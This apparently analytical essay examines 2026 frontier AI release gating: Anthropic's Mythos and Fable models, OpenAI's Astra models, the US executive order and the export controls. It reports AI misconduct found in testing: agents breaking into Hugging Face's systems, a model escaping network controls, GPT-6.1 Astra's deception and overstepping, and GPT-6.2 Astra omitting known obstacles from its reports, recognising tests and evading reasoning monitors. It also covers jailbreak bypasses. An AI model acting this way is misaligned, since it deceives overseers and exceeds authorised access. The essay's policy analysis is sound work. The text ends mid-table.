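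Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 contained a stronger promise, to pause training if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026 and relies more on published risk reports and safety roadmaps. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A promise to pause matters most when competitors are close, because that is when a company is most tempted to continue. The usual argument for such a change is that when a cautious developer stops alone, less cautious ones set the pace.

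### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Six weeks after that change, on 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said that it did not plan to make the model generally available. Its main evidence, in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), was that the model had found thousands of zero-days, flaws unknown to a program's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw. The maintainers had already fixed these two, so outsiders could check the claims. For many other flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that lets the company prove later what it knew.

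The UK AI Security Institute also tested Mythos Preview that month. The model succeeded at 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking exercises. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so the result is better evidence about poorly defended companies than about well-defended ones such as large banks.

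Anthropic gave access to the model through a programme called Project Glasswing. The outside launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software could also use the model to search for flaws in their own code and open-source code. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free usage and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

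Anthropic made wider release of Claude Mythos conditional on safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, but it set no required score or date. It planned to try the safeguards first on a less capable model. The software developer Willison (2026) supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

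On 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, adding industries such as power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet security requirements first. The evidence for this step was the first group's record. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that some 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that checking and fixing flaws had become slower than finding them. The company also expected many other developers to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, so defenders had limited time to prepare.

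### One model, two products

In its 2 June announcement, Anthropic wrote that general release would require highly robust safeguards, and that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built them yet. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public and said the safeguards were robust enough. In the launch post, Anthropic credited several months of work, but that does not explain why its judgement changed within a week.

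Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 on the same day. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Fable 5 was for everyone and Mythos 5 was for vetted partners. Both are the same underlying model with different safeguards. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. When they detect one, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. In early data, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Members of Project Glasswing could use Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity classifiers, and Anthropic planned to let a few biology researchers use it with only the biology and chemistry classifiers removed.

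This design lets a developer restrict access much more selectively. Anthropic had to give each organisation access to all of Mythos Preview or none of it, even though most uses of the model had nothing to do with hacking. With Fable 5, it could let everyone use the model for most subjects and limit the dangerous ones to a short list of users. The design also makes public safety depend on the classifiers, because everyone with an account is now using the model that Anthropic had thought too dangerous to release without them. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that in recent testing Mythos took 31 minutes to write an attack on an already disclosed flaw in Windows.

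Anthropic published several test results to support the release. With the classifiers on, Fable 5 made no progress on a set of hacking tasks, though nobody in that test was trying to evade the classifiers. Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards across many requests, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours. The testing firms it engaged found none either, but the UK institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic concedes that preventing such jailbreaks completely is probably impossible. It aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale. The tests support this more modest claim better than they support "safe for general use".

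These precautions also burdened legitimate users. Most questions about biology and chemistry went to the older model, and Anthropic began keeping all business customers' traffic with the new models for 30 days to investigate attacks. Anthropic staged part of the rollout for reasons unrelated to safety. It planned to include Fable 5 in subscriptions at no extra charge only until 22 June, because it expected very high demand and had limited computing capacity.

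The US government's export order interrupted access to both products three days after the launch. Since 6 October, Anthropic has offered security professionals three tiers of access to its most capable models, with weaker classifiers than the public gets. It is moving the Glasswing members into one of these tiers.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had to apply its Critical threshold for the first time in August 2026. On 7 August, it warned in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that level of hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, while it strengthened its controls. It kept a large training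 run for later versions of Astra on hold until 28 August.

On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra as Critical. A model meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit zero-days in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write working attacks on known flaws. Since Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 recent flaws in V8, part of Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and found two zero-days in the process. In expert-led assessments, it also produced working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

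OpenAI then had to show that its safeguards could deal with both malicious users and a model that exceeds its instructions. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests about hacking, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. That left roughly one request in 12 to Astra for classifiers and monitoring to catch. In a simulation designed after the Hugging Face break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI ran that comparison without its production safeguards to see how the models would behave on their own.

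OpenAI began a limited release of Astra on 3 September. Ordinary users got the model with safeguards that OpenAI expected would also interrupt some legitimate work. A small group of testers got access first for advanced cybersecurity work, and other defenders were to follow through Daybreak Blue, part of OpenAI's Daybreak programme for wider access to its most advanced capabilities.

The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified what safeguards would be enough. Constantin (2026) reported on 18 August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework and that its new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. *Path to Astra* names the two dangers the safeguards must cover but gives no score they had to reach. So OpenAI was working out the standard and judging Astra's safeguards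 within the same few weeks.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back

In late September OpenAI cancelled the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had done poorly on tests of alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer and users intend. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it was more deceptive than its predecessors and more inclined to exceed its task (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company's explanation, which mentions "staying within scope and authorization" and how the model tells users about the work it has done. This is the clearest case among these releases of a developer holding back a model because of test results, and OpenAI accepted the delay during intense competition with Anthropic.

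OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes at length from its system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's test results. The new version did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. This resembles one of the stated reasons for holding back GPT-6.1. OpenAI also found that the model was less resistant to jailbreaks, and adjusted which requests it refuses.

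GPT-6.1 may have been much worse in these respects, and OpenAI may have had good reasons to treat the two versions differently. Outsiders cannot judge whether it did without a published pass mark. The tests may also be getting less informative. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. If a model behaves well because it recognises that it is being tested, its score is a poor guide to how it will behave with customers.

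### Objections to gates that companies run

Jackson credits OpenAI for holding back GPT-6.1 but argues that a private company should not be making this decision. The company profits from release and employs the people who assess the risk. Their position may also be insecure. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI denies this.

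The companies can answer that they delayed or withheld several valuable models in 2026, and that outsiders help with the testing. Those decisions deserve some weight, although later managers need not make the same choices. The point about outside testing is weaker. Under its framework, OpenAI seeks such testing when it considers this warranted and suitable testers are available. Testers may also hesitate to publish unflattering results if the developer can end their access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets a model early, which would reduce that pressure.

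OpenAI has since called for industry-wide limits on capability and for developers to prove that their safeguards are adequate before crossing one. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories' figures are hard to compare, and outsiders cannot verify those OpenAI has published. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits, so it does not yet answer Jackson.

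Another objection is that early access favours large firms. Several Glasswing launch partners are among the richest companies in the world, and a small security company that competes with CrowdStrike or Palo Alto Networks had to wait for access. Anthropic's best reply is that it chose organisations whose software many others depend on. It estimates that for most of the partners added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. When such an organisation fixes a flaw, everyone who uses its software benefits, including its competitors.

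This reply justifies giving partners access to find and fix flaws in widely used software. It is less convincing for a general-purpose model that also writes excellent code, because a partner could gain a commercial advantage from other uses unless Anthropic prevented them. Anthropic declined to name the members it added in June, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), so outsiders cannot check how it applied its criteria. About 200 organisations then had access, but Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the most advanced tools.

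The hardest objection to answer is that a developer uses and tests a model internally before any external gate applies. The Hugging Face break-in happened during OpenAI's own testing. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that on 20 September a model in training got past OpenAI's network controls and gained limited internet access, and that the company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

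OpenAI has responded by adding earlier checks. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research in a closed environment, use by employees, and release to customers. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. OpenAI also now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has built a control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These measures address the right stage of development, but the reviews are still internal, and the public generally learns of a failure when the company discloses it. A law that required approval only before public release would not have prevented the July break-in or the September incident.

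## The voluntary US review of 2026 and the GPT-5.6 preview

Since 2024, the US government has tested some frontier models before their release under voluntary agreements with their developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024 with the body now called CAISI. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their terms to fit the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

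CAISI mainly tests whether models can help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons. By May it had completed more than 40 assessments, but some were of models already on the market, so the total doesn't show how often CAISI tested a model early enough to influence its release. It also tests Chinese models. In July it judged GLM-5.2 about equal to an American model released six months earlier, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. GLM-5.2's developer had already published the weights in June, so the assessment could inform buyers and officials but could not delay the release.

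CAISI has little power of its own. Congress has not established it by statute, and under a voluntary agreement a developer that disagrees with a test result can release the model anyway. The White House also strongly influences who runs the centre. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost the post of director after four days. Officials had reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration.

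### How 90 days became 30

The day before the new agreements, reports appeared that Claude Mythos had led the administration to consider a compulsory review of models before release. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, later compared such a review to the FDA's treatment of drugs. Taken literally, the comparison would mean a legal ban on releasing a model until an agency had approved it.

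The Next Web's *Trump signs downsized AI executive order* reports that a draft order provided for 90 days of review before release and gave the government formal authority to evaluate frontier models. Trump cancelled the signing ceremony on 21 May, worried that the order "could dull America's edge on AI technology". The Daily Signal's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* says that David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders had reportedly called him. The Next Web describes the 90-day review as mandatory, but the White House never issued the draft, so the review's legal force is harder to confirm than its length.

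EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that industry representatives had argued the longer window would slow product releases. The release dates give this some support. Anthropic launched Fable 5 only 63 days after it announced Mythos Preview, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after it began rolling out GPT-6 Astra. At that pace, a developer could have a better model ready before a 90-day review of the last one ended. But a 90-day review need not delay a release by 90 days, because government testers can work at the same time as the developer's own.

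On 2 June Trump signed a narrower version, Executive Order 14409, which provides for a voluntary framework and a window of up to 30 days.

### What the order actually provides

Much of the order is about defending computer systems. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order treats AI as a strategic asset and as a new means of attack. The rules on release are in section 3 of the official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

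| Part of a phased regime | What section 3 provides |
|---|---|
| Models covered | Any model whose hacking ability meets a threshold in a classified benchmarking process |
| Who designates them | The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials |
| Government access | Up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners" |
| Early users | The developer and the government select them together |
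| Standard for passing | None |
| If the government is late | No rule |

The text calls a model that meets the threshold a "covered frontier model." The threshold concerns cyber capability alone, so the framework would not cover a model that was dangerous only because of its knowledge of biology, even though CAISI tests for that danger under its own agreements.

The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, has a larger role than CAISI. The Treasury, the NSA, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, design the benchmark and the framework. The Commerce Department, acting through CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is only one of those they must consult. Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) stresses that an intelligence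 agency makes the final designation, rather than a civilian body such as NIST.

The NSA is a reasonable choice because it employs many of the government's best judges of hacking ability. But it also uses software flaws to spy on foreign targets, so a model that finds thousands of unknown flaws is valuable to the agency for reasons other than safety. The order requires confidentiality and limits on how the government may use a model it receives, but leaves the details to the framework.

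Under the order, the government's access period of up to 30 days comes before a model's release to trusted partners, which is an earlier stage than public release. Many summaries, including The Next Web's, describe it as a period before public release. If a developer plans to give its partners a model on 1 September and offer it to the public in October, the government could have access from 2 August. The order sets no minimum interval between the partners' access and the public's, and it doesn't specify when the window opens if the developer skips the partner stage. "Up to 30 days" sets a maximum, so ten days of access would satisfy the text.

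Unlike the FDA, which can stop a trial during its own 30-day review, the government gets time to examine the model under section 3 but no power to refuse its release. A developer may proceed even if the government reports problems or does not respond, which is nearly the opposite of what Hassett's comparison implied.

Section 3(c) provides that nothing in "this section" authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for the development, publication, release or distribution of AI models. That prevents officials from citing section 3 as authority for compulsory approval, but it doesn't forbid them to use another law for the same purpose. Section 5 expressly preserves agencies' existing powers. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used its export powers to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without relying on section 3.

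The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. If officials kept a model for 60 days, the developer could not sue them for violating the order, though it might have a claim under another law.

One provision in section 2 is relevant to the complaint that early access favours large firms. It requires CISA to issue directives and guidance that help smaller operators, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. How much this helps depends on whether those operators have staff who can use such a model.

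### A framework that outsiders cannot read

Officials had 60 days to design the framework, a period that ended on 1 August according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). Three days before the deadline, the framework was close to final, but Hess's *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (2026) still listed basic uncertainties: how the review would work, what counted as a frontier model, and whether taking part was really voluntary.

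The White House finalised the framework in August but did not publish it. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and on 13 October, when Conner wrote about it. He asks who has access to the document and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters to the UK AI Security Institute, which has tested several of Anthropic's models.

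Secrecy is easier to defend for the benchmark than for the framework. If the government published its hacking tests, developers could train a model to score just below the threshold, and foreign governments could learn which attacks American testers can recognise. The order therefore calls for a classified benchmark and lets officials share results with developers where appropriate. It doesn't require the framework to be classified. A document that explains whom to contact, how long a review lasts and how officials choose partners would do little to help an attacker.

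Developers can decline the review, but because of the secrecy they cannot tell on their own whether the designation applies to their models. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* therefore advises those building models with strong hacking abilities to expect to consult the government. The law firm also notes that the order does not define "trusted partners".

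The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for documents about the framework, and in November the administration refused to release them. Suits for government records usually rely on the Freedom of Information Act, which exempts properly classified material, trade secrets and much internal deliberation. The first two exemptions could well cover the benchmark and whatever developers disclosed about their models.

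The framework itself may be harder to withhold if agencies are applying it. In NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co. (1975), the Supreme Court held that the exemption for internal deliberation does not protect documents that state an agency's working law. The administration could answer that a voluntary framework is not law, or that this one contains classified material. Even then, the act generally requires an agency to release any part it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts.

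### The GPT-5.6 preview

The government's best-documented request to delay a release came before the framework existed. On 26 June, OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) quotes a statement of that date from an unnamed developer, and the details match OpenAI's release. The developer said it had shown the model's capabilities to the government and, at the government's request, was starting with a small group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". It called this a short-term step and the best way to reach wider availability within weeks.

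OpenAI confirmed that the government had asked it to limit its newest model, and *US government allows Anthropic limited release of AI model* (Gold, 2026) also reported the request. It is less clear who chose the customers. The Decoder reported that officials would approve them one by one, but OpenAI's statement mentions only sharing their participation with the government, which would not necessarily give officials a veto.

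Later reporting supports the stronger account. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people familiar with the matter as saying that the administration was deciding which companies and organisations could use the latest models. A White House official told CNBC that it does not provide approvals for private companies' releases. Both could be true, because officials might approve each early customer while leaving the public launch to the developer. Altman's complaint about who picked the customers also fits the anonymous accounts better than it fits mere notification.

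The government has a reasonable case for having some say in the choice. The June order also created a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of repairs, and the White House launched it in mid-July. Officials running it may know of a vulnerable water utility or telephone network that is not among OpenAI's customers. They can also keep several companies from searching the same software while other programs go unchecked.

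Altman's objection is stronger when early access brings a commercial advantage, because officials who choose among competitors can reward political allies. Published criteria would reduce that risk, but the order has none. It also leaves open who prevails if the developer and the government disagree about a partner.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. The delay for most customers was much shorter than the 90 days in the abandoned draft, but the order did not provide for this kind of restriction. Under section 3, the government gets access to a model before the partners do, and nothing requires public release to wait for the partner stage. OpenAI described the preview as temporary while it worked with the administration on the framework and on a repeatable process for later releases.

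### What was voluntary about it

The preview was voluntary in the sense that no published order required it. OpenAI also had reasons to agree. It could avoid a public quarrel with the government, help shape the coming framework, and perhaps reach a full release sooner than if officials had remained opposed. Its chief executive publicly criticised part of the arrangement, which suggests some bargaining was possible.

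But OpenAI made its decision two weeks after the government imposed export controls on the newest models from Anthropic, a direct competitor. Mondaq reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. OpenAI could see that a release against the government's wishes might lead to similar controls, which would be far more disruptive than a short preview.

On the day of the preview, the Foundation for American Innovation, a policy group, argued in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the June order had really created an involuntary approval system, and cited Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof. Both cases show that the administration was willing to restrict a release, but they are weaker evidence about the order, because the export controls rested on another law and the framework did not yet exist when OpenAI agreed to the preview.

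OpenAI probably consented out of both self-interest and a realistic fear of worse treatment. Public evidence doesn't show which mattered more, but internal messages between officials and the company would help to settle that. Customers outside the preview had not consented. Their access depended on a choice made by OpenAI, the government or both, and the order gave them no procedure for applying or appealing.

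### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a second set of commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI. The accord deals mainly with how developers control their models. Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI but did not sign the accord.

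iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) lists what the companies promised:

- strong internal controls to track what their models can do
- internal teams to run those controls
- cooperation with independent outside auditors
- an independent committee to oversee the teams

The committee works at board level, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump called the Accord morally binding, but it is voluntary, and none of these promises gives an official the power to block a release.

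A voluntary promise can later have legal effects. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that such commitments may shape expectations of reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. For instance, if an unaudited model caused serious damage, an injured party could cite the Accord as evidence that careful developers use auditors.

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, as CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reports. He chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead the Force, which coordinates federal work on AI. Riley's *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (2026) calls him the administration's AI czar. A similarly named Justice Department unit, announced on 5 November, does not review releases. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super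 Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes it as a unit against fraud, organised crime and interference by foreign states.

Members of the Force met the signatories on 3 December to set dates. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. They are also to announce by that date a process for internal controls, including controls that stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have their board committees meet by then.

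These dates make the Accord easier to check, and the control on unexpected access addresses the kind of failure behind the Hugging Face break-in. But a company can hire an auditor on 31 December and still release a model before the auditor has examined it. The company also chooses and presumably pays the auditor, so its audits have the same independence problem as other testing arranged by developers. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) quotes Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, who warns that oversight is getting harder as models become more powerful. The institute wants compulsory audits for every frontier developer, but Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself.

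### Whether release now requires approval

By December, some informed observers described American practice as licensing in all but name. Hashim, Irwin and Ford write in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer newsletter, 4 December 2026) that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. They make the point in passing and cite no document or case for it. Conner also refers to a "de facto" licensing system in the title of an October piece.

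The government did require permission for two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. June's export controls made the company seek a licence before any foreign national could use them, and it disabled both for everyone. Officials first let selected partners use Mythos 5, then lifted the controls at the end of the month (Kelley and DiMolfetta, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*, 1 July 2026). Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July. Later that month, National Law Review still described Mythos 5 as limited to approved US institutions.

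GPT-5.6 is harder to classify. If officials did choose the preview's customers, it is fair to call that part of the arrangement approval in practice. That description is less certain for the public launch on 9 July, because the public record doesn't show whether officials formally cleared it or whether OpenAI could have launched earlier without consequences.

The public evidence does not establish that every frontier model released since August has needed government approval. OpenAI has published detailed reasons for its decisions on GPT-6 Astra and its successors, relying heavily on its own tests. These accounts do not rule out an undisclosed government veto, which the secret framework makes harder to detect. But the text of section 3 and the White House's denial both suggest that there is no general requirement. Even so, Anthropic's experience gives any developer good reason to ask the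 government before releasing a model with strong hacking abilities.

The framework's text would only partly show whether the review is voluntary. Even if it never mentions approval, officials could in effect veto a release if developers expect punishment for ignoring advice. How officials respond to a refusal would be better evidence. If a developer released a covered frontier model over officials' objections and suffered no retaliation, the review would look much more voluntary than it did in June.

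## The export order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and a customer's lawsuit

Ten days after President Trump signed an order that provided only for voluntary review, the Commerce Department used export law to restrict Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had already released. One of Anthropic's customers sued. The government withdrew the export order before a judge could decide whether it was lawful, so the case is useful mainly for its arguments.

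### From launch to withdrawal

Anthropic launched both models on 9 June 2026. It released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to vetted partners. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), citing Reuters, quotes a person close to Anthropic as saying that the government had helped test Fable 5 before the launch and had approved its deployment.

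At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model or transferring it to a foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It disabled both models for all customers because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time and the letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". Its other models stayed available. The licence requirement was to last until further notice, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), so the models would stay off by default.

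Anthropic's technical staff then met officials almost daily. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. He wrote that the talks had "yielded significant progress", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The letter did not extend this exemption to Fable 5, and Lutnick reserved the right to adjust the licence requirements again, as Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reports. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models.

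In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic announced on 30 June that the controls had ended and that users worldwide would get the model back on 1 July. It mentioned no nationality checks. Lutnick's announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, ended the licence requirement for foreign nationals inside the United States as well, so the June order no longer gave Anthropic any reason to check users' nationality. Two press accounts conflict with these statements. corsummit's *Fable 5 restored* (2026) reports that the model returned on 18 June with nationality checks, and Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) dates its return to 30 June. The 18 June date is also inconsistent with a U.S. House of Representatives (2026) letter of that day, in which two Republicans and two Democrats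 referred to the model's "continued unavailability".

Mythos 5 returned more gradually. On 30 June Anthropic was still coordinating with the government to restore access for the other members of Project Glasswing. Officials therefore kept some influence over who used the model after lifting the formal requirement.

### The government's reason and Anthropic's reply

The letter's stated reason was an unacceptable risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain or use the models. The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that it imposed the controls only after the company refused (summarised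 in Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, testified to a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and was not "based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). He would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. When asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the department's testing centre.

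Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and had exposed only minor software flaws. It later tested other models on the flaws in the report and found that several less capable ones, including Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also identify them. Fable 5 had also demonstrated how an attacker could exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same.

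If those tests are right, removing Fable 5 did not take away any ability that the report had shown attackers could get from it. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and outsiders would need the Amazon report to repeat them. Officials may also have worried less about the report's examples than about what a more persistent user could do with the same bypass. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic says the bypass gave no access to those abilities.

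Anthropic ended the dispute partly by adding a classifier that blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases. With this change, its safeguards also block harmless programming requests more often. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That makes Kessler's reliance on CAISI harder to understand, although strong safeguards can still have a gap that officials want closed. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, and computing capacity for joint research. These commitments go well beyond fixing one fault, which suggests that the order gave the government considerable bargaining power.

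Anthropic also objected more broadly that applying the same standard to every developer would stop almost all new releases, because probably no developer can prevent every bypass. It thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in a statute.

### How a letter to one company can require a licence

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of goods, software and technology that could threaten national security. Kessler's bureau usually does this by publishing rules that list controlled items and destinations, so an exporter can look up whether its product needs a licence.

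The bureau can also use an "is informed" letter to notify a company privately that particular exports now require a licence. The requirement applies immediately, with no public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific buyers in China, often before making a public rule. Kessler told the committee that, unlike decisions on licence applications, the letters do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments.

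The letter of 12 June cited two legal grounds. One was section 744.22(b) of the department's export regulations, which allows a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use in certain countries. The other was section 4817(b)(1) of the act, which authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the second power before.

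Neither ground fits the order well. The regulation is about particular countries, while the letter covered foreign nationals from everywhere, including close allies. The law firm Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on that basis unprecedented (*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). The department could answer that a Russian or Chinese agency can easily open an account through a third country, so a list of blocked countries would be easy to evade. That is a reasonable argument for restricting foreign customers, but a much weaker one for denying access to a Canadian or British engineer whom Anthropic already employs and supervises.

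The objection to the second ground is procedural. In their June letter, the four House members asked whether the department had followed an interagency and public notice process before it treated the models as an emerging technology. They read section 4817(b)(2) as requiring that process. Kessler confirmed that no interagency review took place and argued that none was necessary. But his explanation was about "is informed" letters in general, and it does not show that the department could skip steps that a different part of the act requires.

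### What leaves the country when someone uses a model

Sending software or blueprints abroad is an export. Under the regulations, a company also makes an export, called a deemed export, when it releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The law treats this as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence, because the person can take the knowledge home. For example, showing controlled designs to a French engineer working in Seattle on a temporary visa counts as exporting them to France. If she becomes a lawful permanent resident of the United States, showing her the designs no longer counts as an export.

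A Fable 5 user sends a question to Anthropic's servers and gets an answer. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things in that exchange that the government might regard as the export.

| Possible export | Who would be affected | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees who can handle them | Customers never receive the weights |
| Answers containing controlled information | Foreign users who get such answers | The letter restricts the models and specifies no kind of answer |
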